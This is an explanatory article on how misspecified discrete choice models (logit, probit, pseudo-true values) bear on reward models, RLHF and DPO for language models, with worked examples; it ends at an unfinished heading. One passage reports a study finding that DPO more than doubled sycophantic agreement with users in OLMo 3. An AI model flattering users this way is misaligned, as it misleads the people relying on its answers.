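# What discrete choice econometrics learned about misspecified choice models, and what carries over to preference-trained language models

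## How choice models infer utility, and how language models use them

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how people choose between separate options, such as taking the bus or driving, or accepting one job offer over another. Ordinary demand analysis instead explains how much of a good a person buys. Transport planners were the first to apply discrete choice models, to predict how people would travel to work, and marketing researchers, labour economists and energy forecasters followed. In each field, the researcher observes choices and infers utility from them, which is a number for how good an option is for the person choosing.

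Language model developers now do much the same with text. A person reads two responses to a question and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to estimate a score for any response, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The statistical model connecting choices to scores is usually the logit with two options, the simplest of economists' choice models. Economists have used it since the 1970s and know in some detail what happens to the estimates when its assumptions are false.

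In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed treating an option's effect on a person as random, so that the same person might rank the same two options differently on different days. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for paired comparisons now called the Bradley-Terry model. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), a working paper published in 1974, introduced the economic version. Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on the psychological work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

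### A commuter, a bus and a car

Suppose a commuter can take a bus that needs 40 minutes and costs $2, or drive for 25 minutes at a cost of $5. A random utility model gives each option a utility with two parts:

U(car) = V(car) + ε(car)

U(bus) = V(bus) + ε(bus)

The systematic utility V depends on what the researcher has recorded, here time and cost. The error ε holds everything else, such as rain, a heavy bag or a dislike of traffic. The commuter takes whichever option has the higher total utility, V + ε. The bag is a good reason to drive and counts as error only because the researcher does not see it, so the commuter need not be choosing at random.

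The commuter drives when ε(bus) − ε(car) is smaller than V(car) − V(bus). Write Δ for that second difference. Then

P(car) = F(Δ)

where F is the distribution function of the error difference, which gives the probability that the difference falls below a stated number. F is the link function: it turns a gap in utility into a choice probability. The data do not come with an F attached, so the researcher has to assume one.

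The logit follows from assuming that the two errors are independent and that each has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose distribution function is exp(−exp(−e)). Hold the car's error at some value e. The commuter drives if the bus's error is below e + Δ, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−(e + Δ))). Now average over all values of e, weighting each by its Gumbel density, exp(−e) · exp(−exp(−e)). With the substitution s = exp(−e), the average becomes the integral of exp(−s(1 + exp(−Δ))) over s from zero to infinity, and this integral has a simple value:

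P(car) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* extends the argument to more than two options by using the fact that the largest of several independent Gumbel utilities with the same spread also has a Gumbel distribution. We can therefore treat all the rivals of option i as a single option, the best of them, and apply the two-option result. The probability of choosing option i is then exp(V(i)) divided by the sum of exp(V(j)) over every option j.

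Normal errors give the probit instead. The difference of two normal errors is also normal, so F becomes the normal distribution function Φ. The two links are close over most of their range but differ in the tails. If the error differences have equal variance, a utility gap that gives the worse option about a 1 in 400 chance of being chosen under the logit gives it about a 1 in 2,100 chance under the probit. The Gumbel assumption is popular in large part because it gives a closed formula for the choice probabilities, which the probit lacks once there are several options.

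### Location and scale

If each minute of travel lowers the commuter's utility by 0.06 and each dollar lowers it by 0.2, the car has V = −2.5 and the bus has V = −2.8. Under the logit model, this gap of 0.3 implies a 57 percent chance of driving.

Adding 10 to both utilities leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because only the difference between the utilities enters the formula. Multiplying both utilities by 3, errors included, also leaves the choice unchanged, because the larger total is still larger. Data on choices therefore cannot reveal the variance of the errors, according to *Binary Choice*, lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL. Choices do identify the scale, which is the size of utility differences relative to the spread of the errors, in the sense that unlimited data would determine it uniquely.

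Every estimate therefore rests on two conventions. One fixes the location, for instance by setting one option's constant term to zero, and the other fixes the spread of the errors. Logit software uses the standard Gumbel distribution, which gives each option's error a variance of π²/6, or about 1.6 (SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*). The difference between two such errors has variance π²/3. The two-option probit usually sets this variance to 1, according to the online textbook chapter *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables*, so a probit fitted to the same trips will have smaller coefficients than a logit, by a factor of very roughly 1.8, although the two describe the same behaviour.

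The spread of the errors is real even though it cannot be estimated from the data. In a companion note on the scale parameter, Bierlaire warns that this matters most when someone applies the model in a particular setting. If commuters in a second town value time and money exactly as in the first, but unrecorded circumstances vary twice as much, the fitted coefficients there will be 0.03 and 0.1, and the predicted chance of driving falls to 54 percent. Someone who compared raw coefficients would wrongly conclude that people in the second town care half as much about time. The ratio of the two coefficients is the same in both towns because the spread cancels, so a commuter in either town gives up 30 cents to save a minute, or $18 an hour. The chance of choosing the better of the two options approaches 50 percent as the spread grows without limit and 100 percent as it shrinks to zero.

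### What the logit assumes

Economists usually estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed choices most probable. This method assumes that the researcher knows the link function. It also assumes that the errors have the same spread for every person and every question, so a tired commuter's choices are no noisier than an alert one's. Everybody must have the same tastes, meaning the same 0.06 and 0.2. Finally, the errors must be independent across options, so the odds between bus and car do not depend on whether a train also runs. Real data violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Maximum likelihood still produces the estimate that fits best within the wrong model, and whether that estimate is useful depends on which assumption has failed and what the researcher wants from it.

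### From comparisons to a reward model

In the language-model version, an annotator is given a prompt x and chooses between two responses, y and y′. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as a random utility model in which the annotator prefers y to y′ with probability F(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). Here r is the reward, which corresponds to V. With Gumbel errors, F is the logistic function and the model is the Bradley–Terry model.

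A reward model is a neural network that computes r. For each comparison, call the response the annotator picked w and the other one l. The training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

and minimising its sum over all comparisons is maximum likelihood for the two-option logit. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the kinship with older statistics plain. If the last layer of the network computes the reward as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, then fitting those weights is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The commuter's model has two features, which the researcher chose. A reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA has 8,192, and developers normally train the whole network along with the weights, so that the features themselves shift to fit the comparisons.

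The location problem also arises in reward models, separately for each prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the data cannot identify an amount added to the reward of every response to that prompt. Developers often shift rewards to average zero, a convention like fixing the bus's constant. The scale problem also arises. The loss has no parameter for the spread of annotators' errors, so it fixes that spread at the standard Gumbel value.

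Preference training for language models has changed what the error term contains more than it has changed the formula. Halpern and colleagues define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. Carelessness, difficult questions and sincere disagreement between annotators all affect this probability, and a single reward function treats them alike.

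### From reward to policy

An economist might stop at the estimated utilities. A developer goes on to change the language model, which for this purpose is a policy: a distribution π(y | x) over responses to each prompt. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after it has learned from example answers, and looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π, π_ref)

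The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence here is the average under π of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. (Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity, and Liu and colleagues call it τ.) The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from putting all its probability on a single high-scoring answer.

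This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, define a new distribution

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A little rearranging shows that the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π_r). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the best policy: the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. It has the form of a logit itself, with log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β in the place of systematic utility.

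A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt is absorbed by Z(x), so it does no harm that the location of the rewards is unidentified. Their scale does matter. An economist estimating the value of an hour takes a ratio of coefficients, which cancels the error spread, but the policy depends on r/β, which doesn't. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only relative to the annotators' noise. If annotators become twice as noisy, every fitted reward gap halves, and unless the developer also halves β, the policy moves half as far from the reference in log odds.

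In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits the reward model first and then approaches π_r by reinforcement learning: the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Solving the formula for π_r for the reward gives

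r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) would be very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it drops out. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy under training in place of π_r, gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

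loss = −log σ( β log(π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x)) )

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the change is larger when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. DPO is still maximum likelihood for a two-option logit, so it keeps all the assumptions about how people choose, even though it no longer uses a separate network as a reward model.

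### One comparison in numbers

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the annotator preferred that answer. Suppose instead that 100 annotators had judged the pair and 69 had picked the Ramaphosa answer.

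If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the average loss per judgement is 0.693. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.619 when the Ramaphosa answer leads by log(69/31) = 0.80, and rises to 0.747 when it leads by 2. The 31 dissenters keep the gap from widening further. If the data contained only one judgement, or only the majority label, a wider gap would always lower the loss on this pair, and only the need to fit other pairs with the same network would limit the gap. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments keep only the majority label.

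Suppose the reference policy favours the wrong answer by two to one. The solution multiplies the odds for Ramaphosa, the correct answer, by exp(0.8/β), which is the annotators' odds of 69 to 31 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the odds become 1.1 to 1 for Ramaphosa. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is close to 3,000 and the odds become about 1,500 to 1. DPO reaches the same odds. Its policy starts equal to the reference, so the implied gap is zero and the predicted preference is 50 percent. It fits the 69 percent only once β times the change in log odds reaches 0.8.

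Scale conventions matter here too. A probit with unit variance fits the same 69 percent with a gap of 0.50. In the same formula at β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds by about 140. The two models give the same probabilities for the annotators' choices but produce quite different policies until someone adjusts β.

### Preference training in 2026

Training on comparisons is one stage among several, and some developers leave it out. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, generally comes first. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes one common pattern that follows this with preference optimisation and another that follows it with reinforcement learning, whose rewards may come from preferences, written principles or automatic checks. It describes the preference stage as refining the ranking among behaviours that earlier training made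 available. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) had a long stage of learning from a stronger model's outputs, then a short DPO run, then reinforcement learning interleaved with more fine-tuning.

The case for comparisons is weaker where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for such reasoning and agent work. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data had a programmatic check, so training did not need a reward model, whose noise could swamp the training signal.

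Tasks without such a check still need some form of judgement, though not always a Bradley–Terry score. For these tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model, which is trained on extensive human annotation, with the language model itself. The model grades responses against written criteria, and a small, varied set of human annotations supports the training. Human comparisons are still in use among the largest developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers.

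Many of the comparisons now come from machines. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning, so DPO still affects the finished model. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred response came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without anyone comparing the two texts. The DPO loss still fits a choice model to these pairs, and their "error" rate, if the word applies, is how often the small model wrote the better answer.

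## What maximum likelihood estimates when the choice model is wrong

When a researcher fits a logit to choices that no logit describes, the estimated coefficients still converge as the data grow. Building on work by Berk and Huber, White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that, under general conditions, they converge to the values that bring the assumed model as close as possible to the true distribution of choices, as measured by KL divergence. Econometricians call this limit the pseudo-true value.

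### The closest member of the wrong family

For comparisons, the result takes only a few lines. Suppose question i makes up a share w_i of the data, people pick its first option with true probability p_i, and the assumed model with coefficients θ gives that option the probability q_i(θ). As the data grow, the average loss per choice approaches

−Σ w_i [ p_i log q_i(θ) + (1 − p_i) log(1 − q_i(θ)) ]

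This equals Σ w_i KL(p_i, q_i(θ)) plus a term that does not contain θ, where KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Maximum likelihood therefore approaches

θ* = the θ that minimises Σ w_i KL(p_i, q_i(θ))

If some θ reproduces every p_i, the sum is zero at that θ, and maximum likelihood finds it whatever the weights. Otherwise, the estimate depends on the weights, and the model trades a worse fit on rare questions for a better fit on common ones.

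For the two-option logit, let x_i be the difference in features between the two options. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ w_i (p_i − q_i(θ*)) x_i = 0

At the pseudo-true value, the errors in the fitted probabilities average to zero when weighted by each feature, though every error may be large.

Suppose commuters choose between two routes that cost the same. When one route is 10 minutes faster, 60 percent take it, and when it is 40 minutes faster, 75 percent do. A logit with a single coefficient for time cannot match both figures, because matching the first requires a coefficient of 0.041 per minute and matching the second requires 0.027. With unlimited data split evenly between the two time differences, the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.0285. If nine observations in ten involve the 10-minute difference, it is 0.033. The estimated value of a minute therefore differs by about a sixth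 between the two datasets, even though the commuters behave identically in both.

In preference training, the weights depend on which prompts the developer collects and which response pairs annotators see. Developers seldom consider the pseudo-true value when choosing either.

### Why robust standard errors do not repair the estimate

Software's default standard errors assume a correct model. Let A be the curvature of the average loss at θ*, and B the variance of the loss gradient across observations. In large samples, the estimates have variance A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n, which gives what are now called robust, or Huber-White, standard errors. When the model is right, A equals B and this variance reduces to the default, A⁻¹/n. When the model is wrong, A and B usually differ. White showed that the standard tests are then invalid, supplied valid replacements, and used the properties of these matrices to build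 tests for misspecification. Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, extended the theory to conditional models, such as choice models, which describe outcomes given the features without specifying how the features are distributed.

These standard errors measure the uncertainty about θ*. *Robust Inference for Misspecified Models Conditional on Covariates* (Abadie, Imbens and Zheng, 2011) says that in a regression they are valid for the best linear approximation, averaged over the population. That approximation is often useful to know. If a linear regression's only fault is that its errors have unequal spread, θ* is still the true coefficient, and only the standard error needs repair. In a choice model, unequal spread changes the coefficients too. A simulation on Stata's blog fitted a probit to data that violated the equal-spread assumption. Robust standard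 errors gave correct coverage for the pseudo-true value, but tests rejected the true average partial effect (the average change in choice probability when one feature changes) in 100 percent of runs, with or without robust standard errors.

*Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* (Guggisberg, 2018) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for maximum likelihood to be consistent in any random utility model, whether or not the model is correctly specified. For the two-option logit, the true coefficients must satisfy the equation above, so the errors in the model's probabilities at those coefficients must average to zero when multiplied by each feature. There is no general reason for a wrong model to meet this requirement, although certain patterns in the features can make it hold for a rescaled version of the true coefficients. Guggisberg concludes that there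 is little justification for robust standard errors in discrete choice, since they give correct inference about the true coefficients only when the estimator is consistent, and misspecification usually makes it inconsistent.

In one of Guggisberg's simulations, people chose between two options, the true coefficients were −2 and 1, and some people's choices were noisier than others'. At the middle of three levels of uneven noise, the logit's pseudo-true values were −1.13 and 0.74, so the ratio between them was also wrong, at about 1.5 in size instead of 2. With 1,000 people, robust 80 percent intervals covered −1.13 in 84 percent of runs and −2 in none. With 100 people, the intervals were wider and covered −2 in 30 percent of runs.

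The sign of a coefficient is much more reliable. Guggisberg gives sufficient conditions, easy to satisfy, under which the wrong model still recovers the sign. When the true coefficient was zero and noise was uneven, tests at the 20 percent level rejected zero in 18 to 24 percent of runs, close to the expected 20 percent.

### When a pseudo-true value is worth estimating

White warned that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a decision-maker should act on the pseudo-true value anyway. They assume the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly, so there is no sampling noise. In their setup, the unknown θ has a meaning outside the model. In their logit example, it is the log odds of a choice at feature values that do not occur in the data.

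For the commuters, let θ be the log odds of taking a route that is 60 minutes faster. The one-coefficient logit implies log odds of θ/6 at 10 minutes and 2θ/3 at 40 minutes. If the model is wrong, the real log odds differ from these values. Andrews and colleagues split these two differences, or misfits, into a visible component and a hidden one. The visible component is the part that no value of θ can remove, and they call its squared size J. The hidden component moves the fitted θ away from the truth without changing how well the model fits.

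Treating the pseudo-true value as the truth assumes that the hidden component is zero, so that the model is only as wrong as the data show it to be. A Bayesian would reach this position in the limit with a prior under which misfits are vanishingly small and large ones are extremely rare, such as a normal distribution with a tiny variance. But if the Bayesian also gives any weight, however small, to a fixed prior that allows misfits of every size, that prior takes over completely as soon as J is above zero, and the uncertainty about θ returns. It also returns under heavier-tailed priors. Keeping that uncertainty seems right for most applied work, since someone who has seen a model fail where they could check it has little reason to trust it fully where they can't.

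They also offer an interval for θ, centred on the pseudo-true value:

θ* ± t · s · √(J/(k − p))

Here k is the number of observed quantities the model has to match, p is the number of unknowns, t is a critical value from Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom, and s is smaller when the observed quantities are more informative about θ. The interval widens as the fit worsens. For the commuters, a least-squares fit to the two log odds gives an 84 percent chance of taking the route that is 60 minutes faster. The 80 percent interval runs from 76 to 91 percent, and the 95 percent interval from 34 to 98 percent. These intervals include no sampling error. They are wide because, with two questions and one unknown, there is only one spare observation for judging how wrong the model is.

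The intervals have the right coverage on average over the person's prior beliefs, provided those beliefs treat misfits in every direction as equally likely. This condition is strong for choice models, because a wrong link function distorts the probabilities systematically. Still, the problem Andrews and colleagues describe is close to the one a developer faces. Annotators compare responses from existing models, and the reward model must then score the new policy's responses. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source can reveal only the visible misfit.

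### DPO with a policy class that is too small

Direct preference optimization can go wrong in this way even when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, demonstrate. DPO treats β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the reward. A network with d parameters can express only a d-dimensional set of policies, and so only a d-dimensional set of these implicit rewards. The true reward r* has a separate value for every prompt and response, which is vastly more. With unlimited data, DPO chooses the policy whose implicit reward r minimises

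Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)), σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) )

where n(x, y, y′) counts the comparisons of y with y′. This is White's formula again, and geometrically it projects the true reward onto the set that the policy class can express. If the true reward lies in that set, DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. If it lies outside, the policy depends on how often each pair came up.

Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, or one third each. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are α, −α and 0, with α = βθ. Raising response 1 therefore lowers response 2 by the same amount, and response 3 always sits halfway between them. No α can reproduce the true rewards:

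- Response 1 trails response 2 by 1, which requires 2α = −1, or α = −0.5.
- Response 2 leads response 3 by 2, which requires α = −2.
- Response 1 leads response 3 by 1, which requires α = 1.

Now suppose the dataset has 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3, and only 5 of each other pair. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

10[σ(2α) − σ(−1)] + 50[σ(α) − σ(1)] − 5[σ(−α) − σ(2)] = 0

At α = 0.4, the three terms are 4.21, −6.62 and 2.40, which cancel almost exactly. With β = 1, the policy has θ = 0.4 and assigns probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32 to the three responses. The best response is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 2.00 to 1.90.

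More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact choice probabilities. Changing β would not help either. The solution stays at α = 0.4, so θ is 0.4/β, and the expected reward is below 2 for every positive θ. At β = 0.1, the policy picks response 1 about 98 percent of the time and the best response 0.03 percent of the time.

RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lose reward like this, even with the same one-parameter policy. The reference policy has an expected reward of 2 and no KL penalty, so any policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty must have an expected reward of at least 2.

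### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The offsets can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Unrestricted offsets could absorb all of it, leaving the policy nothing to learn, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would make no difference to RLHF. At the reference policy, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to θ is the reference-weighted average of r(y) times the derivative of log π(y). An offset leaves the best direction for the policy unchanged if this average is zero when the offset replaces r(y).

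In the example, the derivatives are 1, −1 and 0, so the restriction makes the offsets for responses 1 and 2 equal. If their common value is c and the offset for response 3 is fixed at zero, the three reward gaps are 2α, −α + c and α + c, and they must equal −1, 2 and 1. The values α = −0.5 and c = 1.5 satisfy all three equations. Since AuxDPO fits every comparison exactly, the counts no longer affect the estimate.

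| Policy | Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO | either | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 2.20 |

For a large network, AuxDPO enforces the restriction only approximately, through a penalty on each training batch. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained either on part of the test benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset, and checked whether the model gave the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though IPO, another DPO variant, beat AuxDPO in one. Training on UltraFeedback raised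 the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the RewardBench v2 benchmark by 32 percent of its starting level with AuxDPO and 14 percent with DPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose 18 percent with AuxDPO and fell 8 percent with DPO. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on which the Llama model wrote its own answers, accuracy rose from 25.4 percent to 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO.

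These gains are large but are only indirect evidence for the explanation. In its favour, AuxDPO had a clear advantage when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which shrinks the policy class. But Gopalan and colleagues note that a network typically has far more parameters than there are comparisons. Such a network could probably fit every training pair without offsets. The formal argument concerns unlimited comparisons over all possible responses, and it is hard to know how much of the failure remains in a network of that size.

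The theory behind AuxDPO is also local. It approximates the curved set of implicit rewards by its tangent space at the reference policy, and the error vanishes only as β grows and the policy stays close to the reference. In the example, the local formula puts the RLHF solution at θ = −1/(2β). At β = 1 this is −0.5, which is exactly AuxDPO's solution. Maximising the full RLHF objective numerically gives about −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about half as far as it should. The guarantee is of little use at β = 0.1, where a modest majority among annotators can multiply the odds between two answers by thousands.

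### A wrong link is a different fault

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the link function is correct but the policy class is too small. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a reward model can assign any score to any response, but the errors are normal, so the true link is the probit. Suppose also that response A leads B by one standard deviation of the error difference, and B leads C by the same amount. People then prefer A to B 84.1 percent of the time, B to C equally often, and A to C 97.7 percent of the time. A logit that matches the first two figures predicts 96.6 percent for the third. A larger network can't remove this discrepancy, because under the logit the log odds of preferring A to C must equal the log odds for A over B plus those for B over C.

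With only two responses, the wrong link would have fitted perfectly and changed only the units of the reward. With three, the fitted scores depend on the counts, as in the DPO example, but the effect is much milder. Whatever the counts, each fitted gap between neighbours lies between 1.67 and 2.09, so the responses stay in the right order. A richer policy class or AuxDPO's offsets can address a reward that the policy cannot express, while a wrong link requires a different or more flexible link. Pooling people with different tastes can cause another kind of misfit, which neither remedy addresses.

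### Choosing the projection on purpose

A researcher whose model is wrong can still choose which approximation to estimate, rather than letting it depend on the sampling counts. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) do this for leaderboards, which rank language models by how often people prefer their answers. They start with the probability that model j beats model k on a given prompt, without assuming its form. They then define each model's score as a chosen function of these probabilities, averaged over prompts. One option is a Bradley–Terry projection, which uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit the log odds for every pair of models, counting each pair once. Another is the Borda score, a model's average chance of beating the others. A third is rank centrality, the share of time a user would spend on each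 model if they kept switching between models according to these probabilities.

Frauen and colleagues estimate the scores by first predicting the probabilities with a flexible machine-learning method. Errors in these predictions would bias the scores, so they add a correction from the comparisons that people judged. For each comparison, they multiply the difference between the judgement and the prediction by the effect of that probability on the score, then divide by the chance that the pair was sampled, so rarely sampled pairs count for more. In simulations, 95 percent intervals contained the true scores in 5 to 20 percent of runs without the correction and 85 to 97 percent with it.

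In their simulations, an estimator that assumed the Bradley–Terry model was the most accurate when that model was true, but the projection with equal weights did better when the simulated preferences departed from it. The choice of score also changes real rankings. On 32,980 prompts from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, with 20 language models, the Bradley–Terry projection differed more from an earlier published ranking than the other two scores did.

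The same idea would fix the policy with three responses. Fitting α to the true reward gaps by least squares, with each pair counted once, gives −0.5 regardless of how often each pair is compared in the dataset. RLHF implicitly works in a similar way. In Gopalan and colleagues' local formula, the RLHF solution is a least-squares projection of the reward that weights each response by its probability under the reference policy, so the comparison counts don't affect the solution once the reward model is accurate.

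The leaderboard method is harder to apply to training. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a leaderboard can collect many judgements of each. A preference dataset may contain a given pair of responses only once and leaves out nearly all the responses a policy could write. Frauen and colleagues' correction requires every pair to have some chance of being selected, and it becomes unstable when that chance is very small.

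## When a wrong error distribution does little harm

In the example with three responses, a logit fitted to choices with normal errors gave the correct order but slightly wrong gaps. Under certain conditions, a wrong link does even less harm, because it multiplies every coefficient by the same constant and so leaves their ratios correct. *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) gave such conditions for discrete choice. *Consistent estimation of limited dependent variable models despite misspecification of distribution* (Ruud, 1986) covers a wider class of models, including those with censored outcomes. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) then proved a version of this result for any method that minimises a convex loss, as the logit does.

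### One constant for every slope

Write z for the difference in features between two options and θ for the true weights, so that the index is t = θ · z. Li and Duan allow any true link at all, provided the features affect the choice only through t. They also assume that a finite best fit exists. The demanding condition concerns the features. Take any set of weights b and look at all the comparisons that share one value of t. The average of b · z among them must be a straight-line function of t. When it is arbitrary which option comes first, the line passes through zero:

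average of b · z given t = d · t

where the number d depends on b. Jointly normal features satisfy this.

To prove this, we take any candidate weights b and group the comparisons by t and by choice. The features affect the choice only through t, so once t is known, the choice carries no further information about z. The average of b · z in every group is therefore still d · t. Because the loss is convex, its average over a group is at least the loss at the group's average, d · t, which is the index that the weights dθ would produce. The weights dθ therefore fit at least as well as b, and since b was arbitrary, the best fit must be a multiple of θ. The multiple is positive whenever a higher index makes an option more likely to be chosen.

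If the commuters' time and cost differences were jointly normal, a logit would thus give the right value of an hour whatever the distribution of their errors. A wrong error distribution would do a developer almost as little harm, since adjusting β offsets a common factor in all the rewards. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) found in simulations with normal features that switching to normal errors lowered a logit's slopes by only about 5 percent.

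Real features rarely meet this condition. Since θ is not known in advance, the condition has to hold in every direction to be safe, which in practice means the features need an elliptical distribution such as the normal. Yes-or-no features don't have one, and neither does a feature entered together with its square. Cramer quotes Ruud's admission that the assumption is "too restrictive to be generally applicable".

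### Two features compared one at a time

Suppose annotators value a cited source at 1 and a correct answer at 2, measured in standard deviations of the error difference, and the errors are normal. In half of the comparisons, the two responses differ only in whether they cite a source, and in the other half, only in whether they are correct. Annotators prefer the response with a source 84.1 percent of the time and the correct response 97.7 percent of the time.

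The logit reproduces both shares exactly, with weights equal to their log odds, 1.67 for the source and 3.76 for correctness. The ratio is 2.25 instead of 2. The condition on the features fails here because the source feature always differs by 1 where the index is 1 but doesn't differ at all where the index is 2. A straight line would require it to differ by 2 there.

These data don't show the error, which appears only when the two features conflict. If people had to choose between a correct answer without a source and a wrong answer with one, 84 percent would pick the correct answer, but the logit predicts 89 percent. A developer also can't fix the policy by adjusting β, because no single value corrects both weights.

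The distortion comes from the tails:

| True gap, in standard deviations | Share preferring the better option | Gap fitted by a logit | Fitted gap divided by true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 3.76 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 10.36 | 2.59 |

For small gaps the last column is nearly constant, so a wrong link acts almost like a change of units. With true weights of 0.5 and 1, the logit would have given a ratio of 2.07 instead of 2, and with weights of 2 and 4 it would have given 2.76. For large gaps, the log odds grow roughly with the square of the gap because normal tails thin out so quickly, whereas the logit assumes that they grow in proportion to it.

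### Why the data seldom reveal the link

With suitable scaling, the logit and probit curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination Between Alternative Binary Response Models*, found that telling such models apart takes large samples with observations at the extremes.

When neighbours among the three responses from the previous section are one standard deviation apart and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best logit is off by only about 0.8 percentage points on each pair. A test at the 5 percent level needs about 7,300 judgements of these pairs to have an 80 percent chance of rejecting the logit, or about 130,000 if neighbours are only half a standard deviation apart.

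Researchers therefore often pick a link for convenience. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for scoring language models on benchmarks, uses the probit because it makes the proofs and computations easier. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) instead proposes learning the link from the comparisons.

### Rankings from win rates

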